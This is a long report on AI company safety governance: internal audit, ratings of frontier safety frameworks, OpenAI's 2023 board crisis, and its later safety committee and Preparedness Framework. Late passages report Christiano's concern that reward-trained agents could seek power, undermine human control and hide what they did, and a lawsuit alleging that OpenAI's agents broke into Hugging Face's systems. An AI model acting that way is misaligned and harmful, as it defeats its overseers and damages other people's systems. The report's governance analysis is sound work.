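Most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year, which may be too slow for AI. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so three newer models could come out between annual audits. They recommend annual audits for governance and other slow-changing areas, and more frequent ones for the highest risks, particularly after a serious incident. A company could also order a limited six-to-eight-week review when something unexpected happens, or use software to check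 some controls continuously.

Even six weeks would be too long for Larch, which had only two weeks until launch. Internal audit is therefore better suited to checking the release process in advance than to settling an argument about one test result. The safety team and the risk executive still need the authority to delay a launch themselves.

Frequent audits also take up the time of safety staff, who have to answer questions and find documents. They can delay products too. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of OpenAI's methods, and that fixing them could have added weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and perhaps for the company, since rushed releases can be expensive. After Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a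 public demonstration, the share price of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by 9%, or about $100 billion in market value.

### Access to evidence

What auditors can conclude depends on what the company lets them see. Gomez and colleagues borrow four categories of evidence from earlier work on outside reviews of safety frameworks:

- Structural evidence includes organisation charts, policies and board minutes. It shows who is supposed to decide.
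- Procedural evidence includes written procedures and system documents, which describe how a control should work.
- Operational evidence, such as interviews and incident records, reveals what staff do in practice.
- Technical evidence includes test results, logs and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

Auditors who see only policies and procedures can judge whether a control makes sense but not whether anyone uses it. Gomez and colleagues cite audits of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft that found staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures. An audit of the documents alone could have missed the problem.

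Technical evidence is the most useful for judging a model and the most dangerous to share, since a thief with the weights could run the model without the company's restrictions. Companies can reduce the danger by limiting how long auditors have access and recording what they do. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, time-limited access to the internal reasoning of two of its models and restricted how much of it Apollo could retrieve. If a company won't allow enough access even with these precautions, Gomez and colleagues want its auditors to state that they can offer only limited assurance.

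### What companies have put in writing

Most AI companies have published little to show that they follow these proposals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management ratings organisation SaferAI, scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Governance makes up a quarter of the overall score and covers decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. On each criterion, a framework scores 0% if it does not mention the practice and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Vague promises score lower than firm ones.

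The median governance score was 20%. This table shows each company's total governance score and its scores on three criteria relevant to the three lines model.

| Company | Governance overall | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 25% | 25% | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 50% | 10% or less |
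| NVIDIA | 23% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Amazon | 21% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Naver | 18% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Cohere | 7% | 25% | 0% | 10% or less |

No company scored well on all three. Under OpenAI's framework, a board committee can review decisions and demand reports from the company's leaders, and the board can reverse a decision. But the framework does not mention internal auditors who could check those reports. Anthropic's framework describes a senior officer responsible for the policy, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether that person makes first-line decisions or challenges them from the second line. Microsoft's framework is subject to the company's independent internal audit, but it does not make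 clear whether the auditors would assess AI risks or only check whether staff had followed procedure.

Companies were much better at explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% on that criterion. They had written down a decision process, but most had not named anyone independent to check it.

A company that adopted the best provision found at any company for each governance criterion would score 75%. The gap between this combined score and the median was larger for governance than for any other part of the assessment. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for measuring AI risk are still developing. If so, most companies could improve their governance without waiting for new research. In a 2023 survey led by Schuett, many of the practices also had broad support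 among 51 experts on AI safety and governance, but this does not show that the practices prevent harm.

The scores should be read with some caution. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that came second for governance. The study assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The researchers also read only the frameworks, so a low score may mean that a company described its arrangements elsewhere or kept them private. Meta and Amazon, for example, scored 0% for internal audit because their AI frameworks give internal auditors no role, even though Schuett found that large technology companies all seem to have them.

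The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, covers more than the frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, its 33 indicators in six areas also draw on evidence such as safety research and the reports that companies publish about their models. Meta scored 21% overall in SaferAI's assessment and Google DeepMind scored 20%, but the index rated Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, which were more detailed in parts of Meta's framework.

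Both ratings measure what companies disclose more than what they do. A company can score well for a promise it later breaks, or score badly despite careful but unpublished work. xAI committed in its framework to sharing its test results, but released Grok 4 without the usual report describing the model and its tests.

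## OpenAI in November 2023: the board dismisses its chief executive

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The episode is probably the best-documented case of an AI company's board using its strongest power against management.

Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk accused Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the company and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Musk's lawyers chose questions to make Altman look dishonest, but the witnesses answered under oath, and OpenAI's lawyers could question them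 too.

### What the board could do, and what it could see

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company that capped investors' returns, because training models had become too expensive to fund from donations. The nonprofit's board kept control, and the mission was supposed to come before investors' profits, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article drawing on Karen Hao's book about the company. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and much more later, but had no seat on the board. The directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor.

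OpenAI's board had six directors in November 2023. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at the company. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Removing Altman took four votes, so the outsiders needed Sutskever's. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam".

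The outside directors had full legal authority but limited knowledge of what happened inside the company. Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at the office about as often as the board met, and believed that Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time. The directors could ask for documents, but first they had to know that something was worth asking about. Toner testified that she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things," according to the Daily Journal.

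Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who has collected material on the episode, cites Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. Labenz noticed that the board had not tried the model and did not know about ways to get around its restrictions. His impression may not hold for every director, but if it is roughly right, the people with the final say over GPT-4 knew less about it than an outside tester did.

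### Four disputes over what directors and executives were told

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board learned of the launch on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*), and she repeated the claim in her testimony. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied in 2024 that ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Their reply is a fair reason to think the launch was not especially dangerous, but it does not contradict Toner's complaint that nobody had told the board.

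The other three disputes concern the Deployment Safety Board, a panel OpenAI shared with Microsoft to review new models before release. Its members were staff, and the company's directors did not sit on it. Toner testified that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to courtroom notes by Lopatto, a reporter at The Verge. She also compared making AI models to alchemy, which Lopatto took to mean that there is no clear-cut way to test whether a model is safe.

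In late 2022, Altman allegedly told the directors that a safety panel had approved certain features of a forthcoming model, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in The New Yorker in April 2026, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* repeats it from Farrow's posts. Altman said in 2024, in general terms, that he disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. If her account is accurate, the directors' right to see documents exposed the discrepancy, but only because one of them doubted Altman's claim and checked it.

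Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the Deployment Safety Board had approved it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged this publicly in 2024. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but the company later acknowledged that it had used an early version and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand. According to later press accounts, the outside directors heard about the test from an employee, after a long meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian deployment among the red flags that led to the dismissal. Microsoft already had the model, so the joint board's approval could protect users only if Microsoft waited for it.

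The last dispute involves Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Peters, in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, and Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports that she answered "no". *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, based on The New Yorker's reporting, and the head of the legal department as Jason Kwon.

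Sutskever had described the same incident in a memo to the outside directors, but his account does not independently confirm it, because he had heard about it from Murati and never asked Kwon. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he could not say whether GPT-4 Turbo had eventually gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

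The directors complained that they could not tell whether OpenAI had followed a safety process, because they relied on Altman to tell them. None of this testimony shows that a model was too dangerous to release. A board can tolerate being uninformed for a while if it trusts the chief executive. Toner told the Swiss broadcaster SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI* that the directors did not get the information they needed to do their job, and that the job was impossible once they no longer trusted Altman.

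### From complaints to a vote

Sutskever and Murati complained about how Altman managed people. After several conversations, the outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo. In it, he accused Altman of setting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

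He sent the memo only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, in a disappearing email. He feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". In this unusual escalation, an executive took a concern straight to the board, bypassing the chief executive, although no formal channel existed for doing so.

Meanwhile, Altman was trying to remove Toner. In October 2023 she and her co-authors had published a paper that criticised the release of ChatGPT for pushing competitors to rush out their own products. Altman said the paper had harmed the company and sought support for dismissing her, according to Inc.'s *OpenAI Ex-Board Member Speaks–Barely–About Altman Firing*. The Decoder also reports an allegation that he met directors one by one and played their statements off against each other. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director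 to publish such an article, and at one point he supported Toner's removal.

Gwern argued at the time, in a comment that Willison (2023) quoted, that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint friendly directors and make the majority permanent. Five directors would have remained, so the argument works only if Sutskever voted with Altman and Brockman. Sutskever wanted Altman gone by then, but the outside directors could not be sure how long that would last, which may have made them hurry.

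The directors hurried their decision. Sutskever's memo suggested people they could speak to, but he testified that he did not know whether anyone had followed up and recalled no discussion of doing so. On 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was dismissed and that an announcement was about to go out.

### How the decision came apart

The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. It appointed Murati as interim chief executive. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, but many were furious.

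The directors never published their evidence. Murati was its main source and was now running the company, so publishing it would have exposed her. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner also described pressure from a company lawyer during those days, calling it an "intimidation" tactic. Even in December, she said little except that the aim had been to strengthen OpenAI. The directors may have had sound legal reasons for caution, but their silence left employees to choose between an unexplained accusation and a chief executive whom most of them liked.

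The directors put their case to Altman only after they had dismissed him. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Farrow and Marantz describe a tense call in which the directors pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception and he answered, "I can't change my personality." Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he did not recall the exchange.

By Sutskever's account, the board also had a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies under Anthropic's leadership. He was very unhappy with this, while the other directors were more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A board that had prepared for the dismissal would probably have decided who would run the company before announcing the dismissal.

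OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. This was right in principle, since a nonprofit that exists to make AI benefit humanity could decide that closing its company served that purpose, but it probably did not reassure employees. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but did not think the company was in them.

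Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, and employees who threatened to leave OpenAI said Microsoft had assured them of jobs there too. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and that Altman return, according to Good Morning America. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers, so Microsoft could have rebuilt much of the company without the nonprofit. The directors would have kept the company's name and some contracts, but almost no staff.

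Many employees also had money at stake. Investors were preparing to buy staff shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, the figure in the Financial Times' *Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup*, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Asked in November 2026 why some 700 employees had threatened to resign, Altman instead credited having brought together people driven by the same mission, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). Both motives may have been at work, along with loyalty and a wish to keep working with colleagues, and we can't tell them apart from the signatures alone.

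Murati was the first to sign, by Hao's account, and Sutskever signed as well. During the crisis, Altman had texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she had replied, "Sam this is very bad," Fortune (2026) reports. Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that she did not withdraw her criticisms of him but backed his return because she believed the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. On 21 November the board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

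### The WilmerHale review

The new board formed a special committee of Taylor and Summers, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to examine the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary but not the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024).

According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust between the board and him. The firm found that worries about whether OpenAI's products were safe or secure had not caused the dismissal. Nor had worries about how fast the company was moving, its finances or what it had told investors, customers and partners. It also concluded that the board's announcement had accurately stated the board's reasons.

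This finding largely matches what Toner said in late 2023, when she attributed the dismissal to a lack of trust rather than to worries about safety. The summary doesn't explain why the board had lost trust in Altman. If he gave the board wrong information about safety approvals, then the dismissal was about trust, but safety processes were part of the reason for it, even though no director thought a particular product was dangerous. The summary mentions neither the Deployment Safety Board nor any of the four disputes, so it neither confirms nor rejects the directors' accounts of them.

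WilmerHale criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It found that they had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. But it also found that they had acted within their "broad discretion", and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". That last finding is a modest defence of Altman, since a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct well short of that standard.

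The firm worked for a committee of the directors who had replaced the old board, and that committee used the findings to endorse Altman's return. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers' independence, though he felt too far removed to judge the investigation itself. Without the full report, outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

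### Too little power, or power badly used

One reading of these events is that the board never had, in practice, the power its charter gave it. It could dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last, because it did not control the staff, the computing power or the money. Employees could leave, and Microsoft could hire them. On this view, no board, however skilful, could permanently remove a chief executive who has a loyal workforce and a rich partner.

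The other reading is that the board had real power and wasted it. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. The directors relied on second-hand evidence without checking it, had not settled on a successor, and explained almost nothing about their decision. They also chose the most drastic remedy available. They could instead have ordered, for example, that no model be released to users until the Deployment Safety Board had sent its decision directly to them. That would have dealt with most of the disputes, and few employees would have threatened to resign over it.

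Murati's and Sutskever's actions are some evidence against the second reading. They knew the evidence better than anyone and still signed the letter, so it is hard to believe that publishing it would have won over hundreds of colleagues who knew less. But they signed when the company already seemed close to collapse, and a fuller explanation on the first day might have prevented the panic that changed their minds.

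The board obtained two concessions that a powerless board would not have. Altman returned without a board seat, and the new directors commissioned an investigation of the dismissal. But Altman regained his seat in March 2024, and the concessions look small next to the loss of three directors. The board seems to have had enough power to challenge the chief executive, but it would have needed careful preparation and some support among senior staff to succeed.

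The two readings have different implications for reform. If bad process was the problem, better process should help. Along with the WilmerHale summary, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, more board committees, and three new directors with experience of running or advising large organisations. It added a board safety committee later in 2024. With these changes, directors should learn of a problem like the Indian test sooner and from more than one person, and management should give way without a crisis when directors object.

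If the problem was dependence, the same changes would not fix it. Directors could learn from a hotline that executives had skipped a review, but they would still have no way to keep engineers who would rather leave with the chief executive. The board would appear stronger but would rarely order anything that management strongly opposed. Reducing that dependence would require changing who controls the staff, the computers and the money, perhaps through contracts that stop a partner from hiring the workforce after a dispute, or a regulator whose orders bind the company regardless of who runs it.

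A board that never overrules management fits either prediction, because the directors may be quietly getting what they want or may have stopped trying. The predictions would be easier to tell apart if the directors imposed a safety decision that the chief executive openly opposed, and the decision stood.

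## OpenAI since 2024: the safety committee, the advisory group and the safety teams

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the board had no committee that reviewed models before release. It now has a safety committee that reviews them and can hold them back. Below the committee, a staff group advises management on dangerous abilities, and management decides how to respond. OpenAI has also reorganised its safety teams several times since 2024, so the people who supply the safety evidence keep changing.

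### From advice to a power to delay

The board formed its first Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was a member, and the committee could only make recommendations, so he advised on safety decisions that he also made as chief executive.

In September 2024 Altman left the committee and its powers grew, as Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* describes. Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; Paul Nakasone, a retired US general; and Adam D'Angelo, the only director who voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat. The committee could now oversee safety tests of major models and delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. OpenAI confirmed this power in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety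 Frameworks*, which it prepared for an international summit in early 2025.

For more than a year, the public did not know whether the committee had ever used its power to delay a model. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Kolter declined to say, citing the confidentiality of the committee's proceedings. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that many other times it had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticises OpenAI's restructuring and tracks its promises, found this encouraging but noted that the dates of the delays and the reasons for them remain unknown.

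Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee can affect a launch date. But management agreed to each delay, so it is still unclear what would happen if the chief executive refused. Management may have known it would lose the argument, or the delays may have been too short to argue over.

### What the 2025 agreements require

OpenAI originally planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise charities and pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had investigated the plans for a year and a half.

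In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Neither state opposed the change, but both obtained promises first. OpenAI made them to California in a signed memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists closely matching ones. Five of them concern safety decisions:

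- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and under the California agreement a contract with the company must give it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release. It can do so even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The California agreement applies this rule to the committee's decisions as well.
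- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the information that its directors get about safety and security.
- Within a year, at least one more Foundation director had to be someone who did not sit on the company's board. Delaware describes this as two directors, including the chair.

Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But they also made those powers harder to remove, because OpenAI must now notify California before any important change to the committee's authority. The Foundation's board can apparently still make such a change, but the state's attorney general would have time to object.

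Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance its public purpose against profit, but the mission-only rule bars OpenAI's directors from considering profit at all on safety issues. The rule's effect depends on what counts as a safety issue, which neither agreement defines. Directors could treat a launch date as a commercial question and a test result as a safety question, although deciding when to launch is often part of deciding how to respond to a test result.

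OpenAI's mission also leaves room for argument. It is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, benefits all of humanity. Under the rule, a director who wants an early release cannot appeal to the share price, but could still argue that the release would help millions of people, or that a more cautious OpenAI would lose influence to a less careful competitor.

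The agreements are clearer about releases than about internal deployment. In the invented Larch example, the model could edit the company's code for weeks before launch. OpenAI's committee oversees model development, so it could probably demand limits on that access as a safeguard. But releases are the only activity the agreements specifically allow it to halt. OpenAI has not published the contract between the Foundation and the company, which may settle whether the committee can also stop internal use or a training run.

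### Information and staff

Kolter's right to information depends on what the company's directors receive, so if managers keep a problem from them, he will not learn about it from their papers. OpenAI's former directors complained in 2023 that problems had been kept from them. Kolter can ask questions, but the agreements give safety researchers no direct way to reach him.

The committee's members are also part-time. In 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later he and four others wrote Not For Private Gain's report, which found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had meanwhile hired people to make grants and run its operations.

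Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's case that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain sees this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten the nonprofit's oversight role. That may be too harsh, since Taylor was asked about staff for safety research, which the nonprofit is not meant to do. But a committee that cannot examine test data itself has to rely on the summary it receives, and its directors may approve a model because nobody has told them what is wrong with it.

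The California agreement requires the company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation's directors could therefore insist on a few analysts for the committee. But those analysts would have to criticise their own employer, and most of the directors also sit on the company's board.

This overlap grew in July 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed two executives to both boards: David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the financial company BNY. Not For Private Gain points out that both companies are OpenAI customers. Directors who serve on both boards know the business well, and a disagreement between the boards is less likely to paralyse the company. But if the company's board has accepted a risk, most of the Foundation's directors would have to overrule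 a decision they had already made as members of that board.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation named Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano, an alignment researcher, worked at OpenAI before joining the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He can observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote at them.

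His appointment satisfied the requirement for another Foundation-only director about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment by campaigners, calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on the company's board too. The committee is more independent than the Foundation's board if its earlier members have all stayed, because two of its five members now have no seat on the company's board.

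In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) sees a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control of AI in the very near term. He puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and stresses that these figures are rough expressions of belief rather than the output of a model.

Christiano reasons that if AI systems could do all AI research, each improvement would produce better AI researchers, who could then make the next improvement faster. He thinks full automation could take anywhere from several months to several years. He also worries that companies train AI agents by rewarding them for results, which could teach an agent to seek power, undermine human control and hide what it has done if doing so earns more reward. He thinks recent incidents show that the danger is no longer only theoretical.

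Christiano does not believe that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce it significantly by improving its safeguards, slowing development if necessary and sharing evidence about the remaining danger. He says his decision neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

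On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company over a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes Christiano's warning about loss of control without naming him. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. A company spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has tested the allegations yet, but the case shows that a state can try to hold the nonprofit responsible along with the business it controls.

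### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

Below the board, OpenAI follows its *Preparedness Framework*, a frontier safety framework it first published in December 2023. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

Each has two thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical capability as one that could open new routes. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches either threshold, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

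The Safety Advisory Group, a body of staff from several departments, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation to management. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that management, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. Management can therefore reject the group's advice and accept a risk that the group considers too high.

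The framework gives the board, not the Safety and Security Committee, the power to reverse management's decisions. The 2025 agreements are stronger because they let the committee itself halt a release. Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for never updating the framework to include this power or to mention that the company and the nonprofit are now separate bodies. The committee has the power regardless, but an employee who relies on the framework could easily think the committee only reviews decisions.

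| Body | Who sits on it | What it can do about a risky model | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | Researchers and engineers | Test the model, build safeguards, report findings | Their managers |
| Safety Advisory Group | Staff from several departments | Recommend safeguards or a delay | Management |
| Management | The chief executive or a chosen deputy | Release, restrict or delay the model | The committee or the board |
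| Safety and Security Committee | Foundation directors | Require safeguards or halt the release | The Foundation's board could change its powers, after warning California |
| Foundation board | Eleven directors, including the chief executive | Reverse a decision; remove the company's directors | Nobody inside OpenAI |

The framework's largest gap is at Critical, its most dangerous level. The online analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached that level, and to stop developing such a model until it had done so. In August 2026 it found early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It then announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its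 safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

In September, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had formally classed Astra as Critical while version 2 was still in force. The coalition argues that OpenAI was improvising safeguards that a framework is meant to settle in advance. In OpenAI's defence, it is hard to write precise safeguards for abilities that nobody has yet seen. But the delay affects who decides, because without a written standard the Safety Advisory Group can say only that a safeguard seems inadequate, not that it falls short of the rules, and management can more easily disagree.

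In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. It mostly concerns models that OpenAI releases, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers internal deployment. It also omits the earlier document's commitments to stop developing a Critical model and to let the Safety Advisory Group judge thresholds and safeguards. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new framework, so it is safer for the company to put its more demanding promises in the Preparedness Framework.

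### The head of preparedness

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a chief risk officer is its head of preparedness. The preparedness team's job was to identify, forecast and measure catastrophic risks from new models. Several people have held the post. Altman publicly advertised it in December 2025, and in February 2026 he announced he had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic.

The Preparedness Framework gives the head of preparedness less authority than the title suggests. SaferAI's ratings gave OpenAI 0% for an executive risk officer, because the framework assigned no senior manager that role. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management makes decisions, so the head of preparedness has no veto. They might still stop a launch by objecting strongly, but only if Altman trusted their judgment.

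It is also unclear how large a team the head of preparedness now has. *OpenAI Report Card* claims that OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident in July 2026. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reported that month that the company was keeping the post. They may both be right if OpenAI kept the post but moved the staff elsewhere. The head would then have to ask other managers for the people and computing power to test a model.

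### The teams that came and went

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, its best-known safety team, to study how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike led it. The company made an unusually specific promise to give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

The promise was less generous than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more computers. OpenAI also published no timetable, so it could withhold most of the promised computing power for years without clearly breaking its word.

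Leike resigned in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever left. He wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with Superalignment, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests. OpenAI disbanded Superalignment and moved its remaining members to other research teams. Later that month, the board formed the first Safety and Security Committee, which could review safety research but could not replace the work Leike's team had lacked the computing power to do.

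Two smaller teams had broader tasks. AGI Readiness advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready. OpenAI then divided his staff among other teams. Mission Alignment, which Joshua Achiam led from September 2024, was meant to help employees and the public understand OpenAI's mission. OpenAI dissolved the team in February 2026, calling this a routine reorganisation, and made Achiam its chief futurist.

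*OpenAI Report Card* counts Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness as four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved in about two years. The teams did very different work. Mission Alignment did not test models for dangerous abilities, so its closure probably had little effect on release decisions. Losing the preparedness team would matter far more, because the Safety Advisory Group needs somebody to measure what a model can do. Closing a team does not always end its research, since its members may continue it elsewhere, but they lose a leader whose main job is to argue for that research when managers divide up the computing power.

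### Integration or independence

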